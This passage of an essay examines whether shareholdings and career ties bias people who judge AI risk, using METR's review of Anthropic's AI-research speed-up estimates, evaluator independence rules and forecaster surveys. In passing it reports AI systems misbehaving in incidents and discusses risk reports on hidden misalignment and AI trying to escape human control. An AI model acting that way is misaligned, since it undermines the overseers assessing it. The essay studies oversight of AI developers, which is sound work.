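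Others think some commitments are too strong to ignore. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of how one medical society wrote its advice on Lyme disease, argues that academics on guideline panels have careers to protect, since citing their own research in a guideline may bring them more funding and promotion. It also quotes a report warning that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory will resist accepting that their field has found nothing. A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) raised a similar worry about the FDA, saying that under the current administration the agency had cancelled nearly all its regular committee meetings. It had instead convened temporary panels on the administration's favourite topics, with "apparent intellectual conflicts of interest."

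These examples are stronger evidence about panels than about individuals. One member with strong views can improve a discussion, but an official who picks ten people with the same view has decided the verdict in advance. Mixing opinions would help more than excluding everyone who has one, which would leave a panel of people who had never thought about the question. For an AI company, mixing opinions would mean asking people who are worried about its models to assess them alongside the people who built them.

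The two sides are also partly arguing about different things. Promotions and reputations are private benefits, even though neither is a financial tie to the company under review, but a belief that a drug works is not a benefit. The safety lead's general confidence that AI can be made safe is a belief of this kind, and a competent judge with no opinion about it would be hard to find. Her approval of the last three models is different, because a damaging finding about the fourth could embarrass her. A company could let her keep her opinions and still ask someone else to check the work she has already approved.

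The FDA has sometimes drawn a similar line. Lurie and colleagues found only four cases in which the agency explained why a member had stepped aside from a meeting. One of these members had led a related clinical trial, and another had invented a competing product. Both may have had money at stake, but both had also helped create something the committee's decision could affect. The inventor disclosed the conflict and spoke at the meeting as a member of the public, so the committee still heard from an expert who had no vote.

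## Do AI risk judges without company shares judge differently?

Nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment, and only a few cases allow even a rough comparison. In the most detailed one, from late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report and much of the private evidence behind it. METR's evaluators agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but they thought AI might already have sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross a warning threshold that Anthropic said it had not reached. The two sides' private estimates were close, and the remaining gap could have several causes besides shares.

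### Anthropic and METR on the speed of AI research

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps build the next, new dangers could appear faster than anyone can check for them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra computing power or some other input, caused the speed-up.

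By the time of the August report, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The report's public version described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

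METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. The same day, it published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining test scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys for the study. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

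Its main analysis used a score that combines results from many tests of AI ability. Anthropic's models improved on this score about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Who made the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report, August | less than 2 times |
| Anthropic, private report, August | just below 2 times |
| METR, from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 times |
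| METR, main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Most of METR's team, overall judgment for October | about 2 times |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. METR's overall judgment concerns well-defined tasks, and the gains may be smaller in open-ended work. The team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

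A small difference in estimates could separate Anthropic's "not yet" from METR's "plausibly", though the two sound like opposite verdicts. Suppose Anthropic privately estimated that the pace had risen to 1.9 times its earlier level and METR estimated 2 times, and each was 80% sure that the truth lay within a factor of 1.5 of its own figure. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a ratio scale, METR would give a 50% chance that the pace had at least doubled, and Anthropic about 44%.

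So the two sides seem to have differed more in what they reported than in what they believed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A company whose leaders own shares might prefer the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions. But a careful researcher could also have written "not yet" if she thought her estimate of just under two was probably too high.

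The threshold itself leaves room for disagreement. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8. Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold if AI only had to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if AI had to double the pace by itself. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had crossed it.

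### Other reasons the verdicts could differ

METR had later data than Anthropic, whose verdict covered models from July or before. METR kept collecting evidence until October 29 and saw newer unreleased models, which made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a one-time jump. Anthropic's position also moved. According to Cotra, Anthropic warned in its early November share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies can face lawsuits for leaving known risks out of such filings, so legal caution may explain the warning just as well as new data does.

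Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, then wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish is the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who make the final decision on each model, and his shares, like every other cofounder's, are worth more than $22 billion. Owning them evidently did not stop him from agreeing with the outsiders in public, though he did so only after METR had published.

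The two sides also had different access to information. METR worked from records and interviews, did not ask to try the unreleased models, and could not force Anthropic to answer requests. Anthropic's own researchers knew more, but disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, so researchers could feel 12 times faster while models improve only twice as fast.

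METR's staff may also have been worried about AI already and found what they expected. METR's stated mission includes giving the world early warnings, and AP (2026) reported its finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Alarming results could help an evaluator's reputation. However, Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at METR, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks before METR's study came out, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. If these figures are comparable, Greenblatt, an outsider, had expected less acceleration than the shareholders at Anthropic reported.

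It is also unclear which answer would have best served Anthropic's shareholders. Investors might welcome news that AI was making the company much better at building AI, which is its core business plan according to Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing. But crossing a threshold in its own safety policy could bring awkward questions and pressure to slow down. The most convenient figure might be just below 2, high enough to impress investors but too low to cross the threshold. Anthropic reported a figure close to that, though it may have been the company's honest best estimate.

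METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers go faster. METR saw this evidence before Anthropic removed it from the published version, so the redactions can't explain why METR reached a different verdict. But they make it hard for anyone else to work out who was right, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's power to redact might also have made METR more cautious about what it wrote, but there is no direct evidence of this.

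### Agreement on the verdict, disagreement on the argument

METR had reached a similar split judgment about Anthropic's previous Risk Report. In February 2026, Anthropic had put the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research at "very low". METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but thought the report's evidence didn't adequately support it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, reassured it.

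Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of its employees. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and lack of detailed answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the case look slightly stronger than it was. One such error is poor evidence of bias, but outsiders did find serious weaknesses in an argument that insiders had been willing to publish. Such weaknesses would matter more for a future model whose risk really was high, because later evidence would not make up for them.

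*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a weaker comparison. In this October 2026 review, METR assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims of their own, working only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

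A reviewer who sees only the company's report can check its reasoning but may not notice what the company has missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed a gap in the company's safety filters that Anthropic itself had overlooked for 11 months. The wording of a risk report can also make disagreement hard to detect. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on several weaker claims that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Two judges who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 1% might both call the risk low and seem to agree, although one estimate is ten times the other.

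Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Evaluators must therefore rely partly on their own judgment.

### How disinterested the outsiders are

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. METR, which is funded mainly by donations, has rules that go further. It accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which it uses for evaluations and its own research.

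METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and has sold her OpenAI shares. The sale removed her financial interest in the company's success, but she may still have friends there and opinions from her time there. Barnes co-wrote the October review of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so her former job might as easily have made her too critical as too lenient.

METR's conflict of interest policy asks staff to write down every potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would trust the assessment materially less. In its November study, METR disclosed that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that METR could still truthfully answer "No" to a standard checklist question about whether any evaluator was working for the company at the same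 time.

The hope of a job can be worth more than some shareholdings. Suppose an evaluator thinks a critical finding would cut her chance of a job from 50% to 30%, and the job would pay $1 million a year more than her current one for four years. The finding would cost her

0.2 × $4 million = $800,000

in expected pay. That is more than seven times what the safety lead, in the earlier example, expected to lose by giving a warning once her company had replaced her shares with cash. But a company that wants rigorous evaluators might be more impressed by a critical finding. And METR's study, which this evaluator worked on, put the speed-up higher than Anthropic had in public.

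The blogger Gyges (2026) is far more critical, and argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not meaningfully independent and, with about 35 people, is too small to check a company of Anthropic's size. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges thinks the usual standards for an accountant's independence would disqualify some of METR's staff. METR also gets free model access that would otherwise cost it millions of dollars.

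Gyges also traces METR's funding back to investors in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy whose main funders are those investors, funded the programme. Gyges concedes that there is no proof that anyone meant the money to reach METR. The grant could matter even if nobody at METR intended to please the investors, but a link this indirect is probably weaker than a salary or a job offer. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, has a more direct link, because some of its income comes from people who work at AI companies.

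None of this proves that METR's verdicts are biased. Despite its ties, METR rejected Anthropic's evidence in the spring and contradicted Anthropic's public estimate in the autumn. But a more distant evaluator might have been harsher, and none has seen the same evidence.

### Working inside the company

Six METR employees have been working in Anthropic's offices since October 2026, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company and see non-public information. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

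Closer access should make the evaluators' judgments better informed, but could also make them less independent. At Google, employees who shared an office made the most similar bets about the company's projects. Six evaluators who eat lunch with Anthropic's researchers may slowly adopt the researchers' view of its models, even if they own no shares and face no veto. Rotating the evaluators would limit this, although newcomers would need time to learn how the company works.

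Anthropic also decides whether the arrangement continues. Gyges thinks METR's staff know they could lose their access if they caused too much trouble. Evaluators who need access to do their work have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whoever pays them. But if Anthropic expelled METR, METR could protest publicly, which would embarrass Anthropic because it has promised outside scrutiny.

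Anthropic pays a different embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would resemble Gujarat's central fund, but the plants in Gujarat could not choose their auditors, and Anthropic chose Accenture.

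### Rules for evaluators and the gaps in them

METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In 2026 the forum published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work, which says that leading AI companies should use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions, including that the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances and that evaluators must disclose their conflicts of interest.

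In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how money and staff move between AI companies, charities and the forum's members. Wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that help set up the evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies had funded the groups that inspected those companies. People involved in the forum then pointed him to AEF-1, and he responded with a second post about what he considers its loopholes.

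The most serious one is that AEF-1 covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or are about to. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that a METR employee who had left OpenAI then worked on a report evaluating OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this. He also found that a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety documentation for GPT-4o later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of that model.

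Another gap is that an evaluator may have financial ties to a competitor of the company it judges. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded evaluators, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the evaluation. The direction of any bias is hard to predict. Such a tie might make an evaluator too hard on OpenAI, but FDA advisers with ties to a competitor were more likely to vote for the drug under review.

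Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for its weak rules on friends and relatives, for letting donors hold AI company shares without disclosing them, and for offering no remedy when evaluators fear losing future access. He argues that the problem lies in the whole structure of money and careers, and that public trust depends on evaluators appearing independent as well as being independent. This is his response to an objection he expects, that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees have sold their shares.

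His examples are evidence of missing disclosures, but he does not show that any evaluator's conclusions were wrong. A stricter rule, such as a four-year ban on former AI company employees, would exclude many of the people who know best how these companies build and test models. The FDA's experience suggests that advisers with industry ties can be more skilled than those without. METR could instead disclose its staff's recent jobs without losing anyone, and readers could decide how much to discount the staff's conclusions.

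### Shareholders who want to slow down

Some employees and leaders of AI companies have called for restraint, which suggests that owning shares doesn't reliably make people play down the risks of AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,100 AI company employees in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Most of the signers probably owned equity. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, though his wealth depends almost entirely on Anthropic's shares.

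These cases are evidence against the strongest version of the argument for cash pay. People can own shares worth millions or even billions and still say publicly that the whole industry is moving too fast. But the signers may not be typical, since even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its staff.

Calling for everyone to slow down also puts less of a shareholder's money at risk than holding back her own company's product. Suppose a six-month delay would reduce Anthropic's value by 5% if every company delayed and by 25% if Anthropic delayed alone. A cofounder with 240 million shares at $97 each would lose about $1.2 billion in the first case and $5.8 billion in the second. An agreement that stopped rivals from catching up might even raise the share price. A shareholder could sincerely support collective restraint and still be biased about whether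 her own company's latest model was safe.

Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Decisions like these are better evidence than a letter, because delay has a commercial cost. But the incidents were public and embarrassing, so shareholders also had an interest in preventing more of them.

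AI companies may also attract people who worry about AI in general but trust their own employer's models. Risk judges assess particular models, and the letter and Amodei's public appeals give little evidence of how shareholders do that.

### Forecasters, academics and industry staff

Surveys give some idea of whether people further from the industry see more danger. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and subject experts debated threats to humanity for months. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, and the discussions changed few minds.

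The superforecasters presumably had less to gain from AI companies' success than many AI experts did. If money were the main influence, their risk estimates should have been higher than the experts', but they were lower. The groups differed in much more than money, though. Some of the experts had made careers of studying AI's dangers, and people may choose that work because they are already worried. The superforecasters also knew less about AI. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% among the experts, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Even with less financial interest in AI, the superforecasters may have underestimated its danger because they underestimated the technology.

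Ordinary AI researchers also give substantial estimates of the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The Forecasting Research Institute later collected forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found no systematic difference between the groups in how fast they expected AI to progress. This suggests that working in industry does not change people's expectations much, at least about speed.

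These surveys grouped people by occupation or forecasting record, not by what they owned. An academic may own shares in an AI company or consult for one, and an industry employee may work at a firm that barely uses AI. The questions were also about AI in general over many years, so a safety lead could give the same answer as a superforecaster and still be far too optimistic about the safeguards she built herself.

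### OpenAI's directors in 2023

When OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, three of the four directors who voted to remove him were outsiders with no shares in the company. If they had acted because they thought OpenAI's models were more dangerous than the staff did, the case would be some evidence that people without shares judge AI risk differently.

It is doubtful that they did. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently part of the reason. Either way, the directors never published a risk estimate to compare with the company's own.

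The case is better evidence about authority. The fourth director, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, voted against Altman and within days signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. The outsiders held out only a little longer. They had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and no shares to give them a financial reason to hesitate, but the staff's threat to leave forced them to give in. If they had blocked a model they thought was too dangerous, the employees could have made the same threat.
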